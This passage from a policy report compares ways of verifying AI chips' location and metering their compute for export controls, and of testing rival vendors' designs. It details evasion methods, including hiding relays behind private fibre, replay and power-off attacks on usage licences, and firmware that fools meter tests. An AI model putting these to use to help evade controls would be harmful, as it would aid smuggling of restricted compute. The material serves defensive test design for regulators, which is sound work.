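B's disadvantage also shrinks if the server sends several challenges and keeps only the fastest reply. If B's delays are independent and spread evenly over the 8 milliseconds, the fastest of 20 replies from an honest chip would be within about 2.3 milliseconds of the minimum 99.9% of the time. The regulator could then lower the threshold to 4.3 milliseconds, which would cut the distance a relay could hide to about 230 km for B and about 30 km for A. This doesn't work if the processor stays slow for minutes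 at a time, because all 20 replies would be late.

The formula can also underestimate how much distance an owner could hide. It assumes that a relayed challenge travels over the same network as an honest one, but public internet routes are often slow and indirect. A signal on a straight fibre between Tokyo and Osaka would take about 2 milliseconds each way, compared with the 4.665 that IAPS used. An owner with a private line could use the difference to hide more than 500 km, even if the timing of honest replies never varied.

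Owners can rent such lines, and IAPS estimates that one strand of unused "dark" fibre costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. A careful test would therefore replace T_min with the time of the fastest reply the owner could arrange, using the best available line and with the chip running at top speed.

### Earlier tests on the public internet

Location spoofing was a problem for websites before it was one for AI chips, because people fake their location to gamble or watch foreign television. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) describes a method that uses three servers surrounding the user's claimed location. If the user is inside the servers' triangle, the three smaller triangles formed by the user and each pair of servers have the same total area as the large one. If the user is outside, their total area is larger. The method treats network delays as distances and compares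 the areas.

Abdou and colleagues tested a location check on PlanetLab, a research network, using machines in the United States and Canada. The check rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false locations (97%) that were more than 200 km from the machine's true position. The smallest region it could confirm was about the size of a circle with a 400 km radius, which is too large to show which side of many borders a machine is on.

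*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a location-checking system for blockchain networks, where operators can earn rewards by lying about where they are and the landmarks may also be dishonest. Each landmark first measures delays to machines at known places and learns the greatest distance associated with each delay. When landmarks later check a machine, the system discards the smallest distance estimates in every direction, in case dishonest landmarks supplied them. With 450 landmarks, it narrowed the location to within 100 km for about 45% of honest machines and within 1,000 km for about 95%. Sheng and colleagues also report that it detected false locations and the use of VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another place.

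Distances learned from measured delays are tighter than the limit set by the speed of light in fibre, which makes the system more precise but easier to fool. In Sheng and colleagues' data, a delay of 30 milliseconds went with distances of roughly 400 to 1,500 km, while light in fibre could travel 3,000 km and back in that time. An owner with a fast private line might therefore be well outside the region the system calculates. According to IAPS, most research assumes that people faking their location have no such line. That assumption is reasonable for someone trying to watch foreign television, but much less so for a smuggler with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

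### Tests on real AI chips

There is little public evidence from tests on AI chips. IAPS didn't test one for its 2024 proposal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a later demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used Google Cloud Run, a pay-as-you-go computing service, for its landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives error rates or mentions any attempt to spoof the check. The demonstration is evidence that an existing chip can take part in a location check, but it doesn't help a regulator compare the H100 with another chip.

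Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, provide the most detailed measurements so far. They wanted to let customers check where a rented GPU is without relying on the vendor's keys. In their first run, a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia timed its connections to 30 of 48 reference points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They report that the measurements ruled out nine of 11 decoy locations, but their table lists only ten and shows Reykjavik as wrongly accepted.

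In the next run, Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction by having 169 devices from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network, time replies from a server containing an Nvidia B200. One device reported an impossibly short time for its registered location, so they excluded that device. Using the other 168, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 km away from it.

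A third run, with 167 devices, located a server containing an older V100 only to within 270 km. Alpay and Alpay attribute the sixfold difference in precision between the B200 and the V100 to the landmarks rather than the chips. The V100's nearest honest landmark was further away and could only limit the distance to 298 km.

These results are only weak evidence of how well the check would work against a cheating owner. The decoys were coordinates on a map, and nobody relayed anything. Even if the decoys had been a random sample of places smugglers use, rejecting all 11 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rejection rate is above 76%. The RIPE Atlas devices also timed a network port on the server, not the GPU. If the owner left the server in place and ran its GPU work on a machine in another country, the devices would still locate the server within 44 km of the data centre.

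Alpay and Alpay try to counter relays by identifying the GPU from a physical fingerprint, which is the pattern of how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern stayed very stable on one GPU through six hours at full load, and it perfectly distinguished two GPUs that were different products. They didn't test two chips of the same model, which is the substitution a smuggler would more likely make. The fingerprint also doesn't measure how far the GPU is from the server.

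In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) use a GPU's fingerprint as its response to the landmark server's challenge. Their program makes parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed. The server sends a different starting number, or seed, each time, so the owner can't replay an old response. The regulator must record each chip's responses to many seeds before sale.

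Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s. They matched a single new answer to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two answers raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). All the GPUs were the same model, so this was a harder test of identity than Alpay and Alpay's, but it was small. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints survive shipping, temperature changes and years of use.

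If the method works at scale, a stolen key would no longer be enough to imitate a chip. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who makes it 1% faster gains 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that timing noise or overclocking could hide that a chip has moved, but they didn't test location or try to cheat the system. Registering a chip would also take almost 12 hours if it needed a fresh seed for every day of five years and each seed needed eight recorded runs, as in the experiment.

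### A radio inside the chip's package

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a location measurement that doesn't involve the server or the public internet. Their design puts a 5G radio, a signing circuit and a lock inside the GPU's package. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each data centre, and the cell's base station would be the landmark.

This design has only been simulated. The simulation used 20 versions of a cell, with 1,000 checks in each, and a threshold that one honest reply in a thousand would fail. The spread was 2.60 milliseconds, which by the formula hides 260 km. With relays added, the check rejected 1% of replies at 50 km, 27% at 150 km, 99% at 250 km and all of them at 300 km.

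Ordinary 5G did far worse. From its spread of 39.28 milliseconds, the formula predicts that a relay could stay hidden at distances up to 3,928 km, but the check caught almost no relayed replies up to 1,000 km and all of them from 2,000 km. Devices on a 5G network have to wait for scheduled slots before they can transmit, and a relayed reply often went out in the same slot as an honest one would have, which hid the extra delay. This is a good reason to run real relays in a test instead of only calculating their effect.

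In the simulation, permanently locking a chip after one failed check would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues instead give the chip a short licence after each successful check, and flag it if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. When they applied this rule to the simulated timings, it flagged no honest chips, all 20 relayed chips at 100 km, typically after 374 checks, and 14 of 20 at 50 km. Repeated checks can therefore expose relays much shorter than the 260 km that a single check would miss.

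An earlier design, PowerCATS, sends the timing signals over the power line. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, its published model could detect an attacker 3,000 km away only if the landmark was within 291 to 619 km of the chip, depending on the settings. Their own limit was 1,410 km. The PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes signals never wait in a queue, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

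Both designs need new hardware. The 5G design also depends on the carrier's cooperation and on a package that the owner can't tamper with. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one device in an otherwise empty cell, so it isn't clear how well the timing would work in a data centre with thousands of chips.

| Work | What sent the timed replies | Attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Machines on a research network | False location claims |
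| Sheng and colleagues | Ordinary internet machines | False locations and VPNs |
| H100 prototype | An AI chip | None reported |
| Alpay and Alpay | Servers containing GPUs | None; decoy coordinates only |
| Tee and Happel | None (they tested identity only) | None |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | A simulated chip and 5G cell | Simulated relays |
| PowerCATS | None (a mathematical model) | A calculated relay |

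None of these experiments had a skilled team try to move a real AI chip without the location check detecting it. The internet studies came closest to testing against a real adversary, but they didn't involve AI chips or owners who could afford private fibre.

### Separating the chip from the network

A location check measures the chip, its server and the network together. An unsigned implementation note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with geolocation researchers. It explains that most AI accelerators can't run the protocol themselves, so the server's main processor has to pass on their signed messages. Some of the timing variation therefore comes from a processor that another company may have made.

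The network can easily matter more than both. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulation, increasing the carrier's slot length from 0.25 ms to 1 ms raised the estimated hidden relay distance from 260 to 973 km. Placing the landmark another 1,000 km away barely changed the estimate, because the extra distance slowed all replies about equally.

A noisy network can also make a bad chip look almost as good as a better one. If the network adds 20 milliseconds of spread, the total could reach 21 milliseconds for chip A and 28 for chip B, enough to hide relays of 2,100 and 2,800 km. Neither check is much use at those distances. With a landmark next door, where the network adds very little spread, B could hide a relay eight times as long as A could. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, notes that a very close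 landmark can make location measurements very precise. Differences between chips will therefore matter more as regulators add landmarks.

A laboratory should first test each chip on the bench, in its normal server and connected by a short cable to a test landmark. Almost all the spread in response times then comes from the chip and the server, and moving the chip to a different server helps to separate the two. For the field test, the laboratory should put both vendors' chips in the same data centre and challenge them alternately, seconds apart, so that congestion affects them equally.

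*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, suggests combining a plain ping with a cryptographic handshake to deal with network congestion. In a bench test, this is a sensible way to isolate the chip's signing time. In real checks, however, the owner controls the machine that answers the ping. If the server simply subtracted the ping time from the handshake time, the owner could delay the ping reply to make the chip look closer than it is.

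### A common test plan

The regulator should use the same landmark servers for every vendor, and preferably run them itself. If each vendor had its own network, the one with more servers would get better results for an equally good chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip manufacturers set up the servers, and Nvidia's software already measures delays to Nvidia's own servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so a shared one should be affordable.

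| Trial | What the laboratory does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | Times replies from each chip model in each region, when idle and when busy | Spread, and the share of honest chips that fail |
| Relay | Moves the chip behind increasing lengths of fibre, with the fastest settings and line an owner could use | Share of relayed chips that pass at each distance |
| Copied key | Puts a test chip's key on an ordinary computer at the approved site | Whether anything besides timing exposes the copy |
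| Compromised landmark | Lets the attacking team control one landmark, then a third of them | How far the team can shift the apparent location |

The owner must not be able to influence the honest baseline. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to set the threshold without the owner interfering. An owner who added 5 milliseconds to every reply during the baseline measurements could later hide an extra 500 km of distance. The laboratory should take these measurements on premises it controls, using chips it bought through normal channels.

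Setting the threshold also requires many measurements of honest replies. A threshold meant to fail one honest reply in a thousand would depend on about one unusually slow reply if it were based on 1,000 measurements, and on about 20 if it were based on 20,000. Collecting 20,000 takes less than six hours at one challenge per second, but it would be better to spread them over a week and at least 20 chips, since network traffic changes through the week and individual chips may differ.

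Every vendor should have to meet the same false-rejection rate. Otherwise a vendor could appear better at catching relays by failing more honest customers. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 50 false alarms a day if 50,000 chips were each checked once daily. The laboratory should therefore test the complete decision rule, including any repeated checks, and count how often it wrongly flags a chip.

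For the relay trials, the laboratory can use coils of fibre to imitate most distances and add at least one real route between cities. If the check detects the spoofing in all of 300 independent trials at a given distance, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the check would miss no more than about 1% of such attempts at that distance. The certificate should state the shortest distance at which each vendor's chip meets that standard. It should also name the region tested, because the vendors' ranking could change where landmarks are sparse.

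Every vendor that relies on timing alone will probably fail the copied-key trial. If the copy signs faster than the real chip, its owner can add a delay to match. The trial is mainly useful for testing additional defences, such as fingerprints. Without them, the difference between vendors depends on how much it costs to extract the key.

The compromised-landmark trial mostly tests the regulator's own system. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the apparent location by about 700 km. If all vendors use the same landmarks, this weakness affects all of them.

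The attack-cost comparison should also include relay attacks. At IAPS's prices, leasing one strand of fibre for 800 km would cost between about $600,000 and $9 million a year, and one line could carry the challenges for every chip in the building. In the earlier invented example, tampering with enough of vendor B's chips cost $50.2 million. If B's spread is 8 milliseconds, a smuggler within 800 km of an approved site can avoid most of that cost by relaying the challenges instead of tampering with the chips.

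## How compute meters can be tested for accuracy and tampering

A chip can pass every location check while its owner uses it to train a model that breaks the rules. A compute meter would help a regulator catch that. Vendors' meters could differ in how accurately they count for an honest owner and in how easily a dishonest owner can make them undercount. Even accuracy is hard to compare, because there is no agreed unit for the work, so two meters that work correctly can give different readings.

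### What a meter could count

O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a compute meter could measure, including use of the arithmetic units, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. All of them can give different totals when the same job runs on another vendor's chip. For example, a chip with more built-in memory fetches the same data less often, and a job that fits on fewer chips sends less traffic between them.

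Clock cycles are the simplest to count, but chips do very different amounts of work in a cycle. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives specifications for two Nvidia chips, which imply that an H100 can do about 541,000 16-bit operations per cycle and a GB200 about 1.21 million. A limit on cycles would therefore allow the GB200's owner 2.2 times as much arithmetic as the H100's owner.

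A meter that counts instructions needs a conversion factor for each chip design, because most AI arithmetic runs on matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. *Pagoda* (2025) uses a factor of 2,048 for Nvidia's Ampere generation. A meter could instead multiply the chip's busy time by its advertised speed, but chips rarely reach that speed. *Democratizing AI* (2025) gives top sustained speeds of 90% of the advertised figure for one Nvidia machine and 82% for another, so this method would overstate their work by at least 11% and 22%.

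Number formats matter even more. An Nvidia A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the total depends on whether an 8-bit operation counts as one operation or half of one. Some chips also skip multiplications by zero (a feature called sparsity), and a vendor could count the skipped operations or leave them out.

Energy use is the least reliable measure of how much computation a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold range on one chip model, the A100, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. The energy depended mostly on the number format and partly on the data.

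### Two honest meters, two totals

In this invented example, a training job needs 8 × 10^24 operations in theory, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Vendor B's chips have less memory than vendor A's, so they discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which repeats about a third of the original work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a larger example, in which a developer declares 10^25 operations but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25.

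Both chips also do some useless arithmetic. Matrix units work on tiles of a fixed size, and when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the chip fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies those too. Suppose every matrix in the job measures 4,200 by 4,200. Vendor A's tiles are 128 wide, so its chips round each side up to 4,224. Vendor B's tiles are 256 wide, so its chips round up to 4,352. The work grows with the cube of the side, so padding adds 1.7% to A's arithmetic and 11.3% to B's.

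| Operations (× 10^24) | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| With recomputation | 8.00 | 10.67 |
| With padding as well (the meter's total) | 8.14 | 11.87 |
| The meter's total if B counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation | 8.14 | 5.93 |

The same job falls below the EU threshold on chip A's meter and above it on chip B's. If B's vendor changes one counting convention, B's total falls below A's without any tampering.

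The regulator therefore has to specify which operations the rule counts. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) distinguishes logical operations, which anyone can calculate from a model's design, from the operations that the hardware executes. A meter can count executed operations directly, but a rule based on them puts owners of chips with little memory at a disadvantage. A rule based on logical operations treats owners equally regardless of their chips' memory, but it relies on the developer to describe the model correctly.

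### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest design reads the performance counters in existing chips through their firmware. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia provide the best recent measurements of its accuracy. Their method multiplies the share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy by the ratio of the chip's current clock speed to its maximum. They tested it with 500 random matrix multiplications in each of seven combinations of chip and number format.

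The raw readings differed from the theoretical amount of arithmetic by an average of 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points of the chip's peak speed. After the readings were corrected for padding, the average error was at most 0.5 points on the H100 and between 0.7 and 1.2 points on the GB200. The counters therefore track executed operations quite closely.

On 608 real training jobs, the counters and the training software disagreed by an average of 6.2 points, a large gap given that the average job used only 25% of peak speed. In one group of jobs, the software was at fault. It reported 54% of peak for a 288-GPU job while the counters showed 26%, and its figure fell to 18% after engineers corrected its formula. The paper's headline correlation of 0.78 excludes 82 jobs with such errors, and including them lowers it to 0.53. Developers calculate the figures they give regulators in much the same way,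 so an honest developer could be wrong by a factor of three.

Pedersen and colleagues tested only their own company's chips and didn't try to cheat the counters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset ordinary performance counters, so cheating might be easy. The method also ignores the chip's general-purpose cores. This hardly matters for honest owners, since matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the arithmetic in a typical language-model layer. A dishonest owner could move work to those cores, but on an H100 they are only a sixteenth as fast as the cores built for matrix multiplication.

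### Purpose-built meters

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and stops performing it when its own allowance runs out. To get around these limits, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

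The blocks have no shared protective enclosure, as Ansari notes, and the owner might find a way to compute without them. They are also better suited to enforcing a limit than to reporting a total. If one vendor's blocks control additions and another's control data routing, the same allowance will permit different amounts of training.

The third design, FlexHEG, puts a separate guarantee processor next to the accelerator, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how these processors could count the work of a whole cluster. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own work twice. The guarantee processors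 would instead keep a separate count for every chip that contributed, which would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

An owner could also split one large training run into several smaller ones and pass the partly trained model off as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect outside data or that the system delay it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

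The guarantee processor still needs an initial count from each accelerator. It could get one from performance counters, the program's code or power use, but errors in those sources would carry over into the count. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. The only FlexHEG prototype they mention takes detailed power measurements, and tamper-resistant meters that count operations have only been proposed.

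### Usage licences

A meter can also enforce a limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a usage licence, a small file signed by the regulator. It contains the chip's ID, the licence's number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles (about six days on an H100 at full speed). The chip checks the file, records the licence as used and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and the chip stops when the meter reaches zero.

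| Attack | Defence | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the owner uses a licence again | The chip remembers the last licence number, or requires a licence that contains a fresh random number | Restore an older copy of the chip's memory and resubmit the licence |
| Copying: the owner loads one licence on many chips | The licence names one chip's permanent ID | Try to change a second chip's ID to match |
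| Power-off: the owner cuts the power before the chip saves its count | The allowance returns to zero at every start, or a capacitor powers a final save | Cut the power at thousands of random moments and compare the saved count with the work done |
| Stockpiling: the owner saves licences for later | Licences expire, or the regulator requires proof that the owner has used the old ones | Try to slow or stop the chip's clock |
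| Forgery: the owner makes false licences | Several regulators must sign each licence | Submit altered licences and inspect how the regulators protect their keys |

Whether these defences work can depend on small design choices, such as where the chip keeps its list of used licences. If the list is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a licence, then restore the old copy and use the licence again. Petrie suggests recording each licence in fuses instead, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years.

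Power-off attacks work on meters that save their count too rarely. If a meter saves once an hour and has no capacitor, an owner who cuts the power every 59 minutes could compute indefinitely without using up the allowance. Resetting the allowance to zero at every start prevents this, but honest owners then lose their unused allowance each time they restart a chip. Vendors that use the same licence format might differ on whether to accept that inconvenience.

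### How rival makers' fuel pumps become equivalent

Legal metrology, the body of law on measuring instruments used in trade, is the closest working model of what a regulator would want from rival vendors' compute meters. It lets drivers trust a fuel pump without knowing who made it.

Testing of measuring instruments starts with type approval, in which an official body examines a maker's design and tests samples under different conditions. Someone then checks each finished instrument against a reference and seals it so nobody can adjust it without leaving a trace. Inspectors later test it in use. For electricity meters, some countries test a random sample from each batch and let the rest stay in service if the sample passes.

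All makers of a given type of meter have to meet the same maximum permissible error, which is 0.5% for fuel pumps in the EU. EU rules also forbid makers to exploit this tolerance by consistently favouring the buyer or the seller. A rule like that would matter for AI chips, because random errors mostly cancel out across a large cluster but a bias doesn't. If every meter in a cluster of 50,000 chips read 2% low, the owner could hide the work of 1,000 chips.

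Two documents extend the system to software. OIML D 31, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, requires an identifier tied to the program, such as a checksum, which an inspector can compare with the certificate. It also separates the software that affects the measurement from the rest, so a maker can change a menu without repeating the whole approval. WELMEC Guide 7.2, from Europe's metrology authorities, sorts instruments into risk classes and requires closer examination of those in higher classes. AI chips could meet the identification requirement through attestation, without a visit from an inspector.

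Approval doesn't prevent fraud. In 2012 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on an FBI bulletin about smart electricity meters in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that utility workers and former employees of the manufacturer were reprogramming meters for $300 to $1,000 per home and about $3,000 per business. They used a laptop and an optical adapter that cost about $400, without taking the meters apart. The utility estimated it could lose $400 million a year. At $1,000 each, altering the meters on 50,000 of vendor A's chips would cost $50 million, about 3% of the chips' assumed price.

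Standard tests can miss tampering when the test conditions are predictable. In 1998 prosecutors in Los Angeles accused four men of fitting fuel pumps with computer chips that overstated how much fuel customers had bought. The pumps measured correctly at five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors normally used. Altered firmware on an AI chip could similarly recognise a well-known test workload and measure compute accurately only while it runs.

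### A reference for AI chips

Inspectors test a fuel pump by filling a measuring can whose volume they can trace to a physical standard. "Useful AI compute" has no such standard, because two developers can do very different amounts of arithmetic to produce equally capable models. A laboratory can only test a compute meter against a narrower quantity, such as the number of operations executed.

A reference does exist for that quantity. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes exactly 2 × M × N × K operations before padding. Pedersen and colleagues could also predict the padded total to within 1,000 operations for Nvidia's main family of multiplication routines. Other vendors would have to disclose enough about their tiles and routines for a laboratory to do the same.

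Electricity companies also compare the total on their customers' meters with the power they sent to the area, but this check works less well for data centres. A regulator could put its own power meter on a data centre, out of the owner's reach, but Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case it couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity of the chips. The limit falls to 0.059 times if the regulator can also use checks such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions.

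Power readings are better for identifying the kind of work being done. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers detected at least 96% of training runs that owners made no effort to hide. For a similar purpose, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses sensors to measure the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Such sensors could reveal training by an owner who declared none, but they don't reliably count operations.

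To compare two vendors' chips, a laboratory should run matrix multiplications of secret, random sizes on both in every number format the rule covers. Both meters should meet the same limits on error and bias. A separate team should then try to make each meter undercount, and report the largest undercount it achieved and what that cost per chip. The regulator should prefer a meter that is accurate to 3% and that the team can't manipulate over one that is accurate to 0.5% but whose reading cheap firmware changes can halve.

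## What bug bounties and public hacking contests show about relative security

The tests described so far rely on a hired team. A company can instead offer money to anyone who defeats its product. A bug bounty is a standing offer, with set payments for different kinds of flaw. A public hacking contest has a fixed target, prize and deadline. Both can attract people with ideas that a small laboratory team would not have had. But if nobody claims the money, it is hard to know whether the chip was too strong or nobody seriously tried.

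### What an unclaimed prize implies about cost

Suppose a vendor offers a prize V for extracting a device key, and a researcher expects to succeed and get paid with probability s. An attempt that costs C is worth making if

s × V > C

If no capable researcher thinks an attack is worth attempting, it probably costs at least the chance of getting paid times the prize (s × V). With a $1 million prize and a 10% chance of getting paid, that lower bound is only $100,000. In the earlier invented example, an attack cost $200,000 to develop for vendor B's chip and $5 million for vendor A's. Neither attack would be worth attempting on those terms, so both prizes would go unclaimed even though A's chip was 25 times as expensive to break.

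Even this bound assumes that capable people know about the offer, can get samples and want the money. They may also be able to sell the flaw for more elsewhere. A class break in A's chips would save the smuggler in that example about $100 million in per-chip costs, so the finder could ask for far more than any bounty pays. Google generally refuses rewards for flaws reported through a broker, but that rule doesn't deter someone who never planned to claim a reward.

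A claimed prize doesn't put a ceiling on the cost either, because some people attack chips for fun or for publicity.

### Raspberry Pi's two challenges

The best-documented hardware case involves a chip that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched its RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024 with signed boot, permanent storage for secrets, and circuits that detect sudden voltage changes. The rules from Raspberry Pi (2024) asked contestants to run unsigned code on the chip and use it to read a stored secret. The prize was $10,000 and the contest lasted a month. Nobody won, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid submissions:

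- Aedan Cullen cut the power to the secret storage at a precise moment during start-up. The chip misread its own settings and turned its debug port back on.
- Marius Muench disturbed the supply voltage so that the chip skipped an instruction and ran code without checking its signature.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser pulse at the chip, which made it check the signature on the wrong piece of firmware.
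- IOActive, a security company, used a focused ion beam to read the stored bits directly, though only in combined pairs.

Hextree, a company that Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found another attack using electromagnetic pulses. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks and notes that microcontrollers often serve as the root of trust in larger systems. The RP2350 is therefore a better stand-in for an accelerator's security processor than you would expect from its price.

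All four winning attacks needed physical access, which the owner of an AI chip has. Raspberry Pi paid the full $20,000 for each and lowered its estimates of how well its voltage detectors worked and how much a laser attack costs. A regulator who had checked after the first month would have found an unclaimed prize and no known breaks.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists fixes for every attack except IOActive's, which exploits the storage cells themselves. Raspberry Pi stopped making the old version and withdrew the remaining stock.

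*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes an attack that broke the A4 outside any contest. Plin used a sensitive infrared camera to find the circuits that control debugging, switched them on with a laser, and read out a test secret. The equipment cost about $250,000, which a $20,000 prize wouldn't cover but a smuggler with $1.5 billion worth of chips could easily afford.

The second challenge offered another $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the chip's encryption software. After three months, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) called the software "thus far unvanquished". The organisers removed some of the protections in February, after nobody had succeeded, and eventually extended the deadline to 31 October 2026.

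Tattikota and Immler (2026), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, extracted the key from this easier version and expect the attack to work on the full one with some extra processing. They needed about 1.1 million power measurements, which their equipment could record in a little over five hours. They started measuring only in August 2026, a year after the contest opened. They also rejected the organisers' terms, which would have required them to hand over all their software with no control over who else received it. They add that only one team could win and that the prize was below normal rates for the work. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it could explain why nobody won for a year, regardless of how strong the encryption was.

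### Larger programmes with cheaper access

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, avoided the cost of samples by letting researchers attack its processors remotely. Its FETT bug bounty ran from July to October 2020 and tested experimental designs meant to stop software from exploiting hardware weaknesses. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on it, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). They found ten flaws, seven of them critical. The Daily Swig reports that most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system.

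DARPA concluded that its FETT bug bounty had proved the value of the designs. But the average researcher spent only about 22 hours on it, while Muench worked on the RP2350 for months. If a serious attempt takes three months of full-time work, FETT's total of 13,000 hours would cover 26 attempts across all the designs. Researchers could also reach the processors only over the internet, so they could not use a probe or a laser on them.

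DARPA (2021) later released the test platform as open source. MeriTalk quotes programme manager Keith Rebello as hoping it would lead to a common benchmark for secure processors. A similar platform could help a regulator compare vendors' firmware, but it would not cover physical attacks.

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, a series of live contests in which contestants have a limited time to break into each product. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports $1,078,750 in prizes for 28 previously unknown flaws, seven of them in the AI category. The 2026 event paid close to $1.3 million for 47 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Nvidia sponsored the contest for the first time that year and had its own category, according to TechIntelPro's *TrendAI Celebrates 47 Zero Day Discoveries at Pwn2Own 2026* (2026), but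 all the targets were software.

Pwn2Own has the advantage of publishing failed attempts. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), Childs reports that an IBM researcher used a single flaw to break Nvidia's Container Toolkit on the first day and won $50,000. Another team failed to get its attack on the same product working in time. If the second team had been the only one to enter, nobody would have broken the toolkit that day.

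The prize money is a poor guide to difficulty because a random draw decides who goes first and later rounds pay less (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). Three contestants broke another Nvidia product, Megatron Bridge, on the first day. The first won $20,000 and the other two won $10,000 each.

### What phone makers and AI-chip makers pay

Phone makers offer much larger prizes. Google pays up to $1.5 million for an attack on the Titan M2, the security chip in its Pixel phones, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. The top prize requires an attack that works without any action by the phone's user and gives the attacker lasting control. Apple offers $2 million for taking control of a device over a network, also without user action. Neither prize is for an attacker who owns the device. The closest match to that case is Apple's $500,000 prize for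 getting sensitive data out of a locked device that the attacker physically holds. Google's January 2025 rules also offered up to $500,000 for obtaining valuable data protected by the Titan M, with the amount depending partly on whether the attack was remote or physical.

Even if the two companies offered the same prizes, their devices might not be equally hard to break, because each company sets its own prizes and conditions. Apple sometimes raises a prize because nobody has claimed it. *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* quotes the company's October 2025 announcement of higher rewards in two categories where nobody had demonstrated a successful attack.

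AI-chip makers offer far less. In late November 2026, Nvidia's public bounty paid $150 to $15,000, covered only its Container and CUDA software toolkits, and excluded attacks that need physical access. As of April 2026, AMD's programme paid up to $30,000 for hardware flaws. It covered server and PC processors and Radeon graphics cards, but not Instinct accelerators, although AMD's *Support Policy* lists Instinct among the products that get security support. AMD also excluded attacks that required opening the case.

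No accelerator vendor appears to offer a public prize for extracting a device key from a chip the attacker owns, so the lack of reported breaks under existing bounty programmes is no evidence that the keys are safe.

### The statistics of silence

Suppose each serious attempt on a chip has the same independent chance p of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

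p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Serious attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

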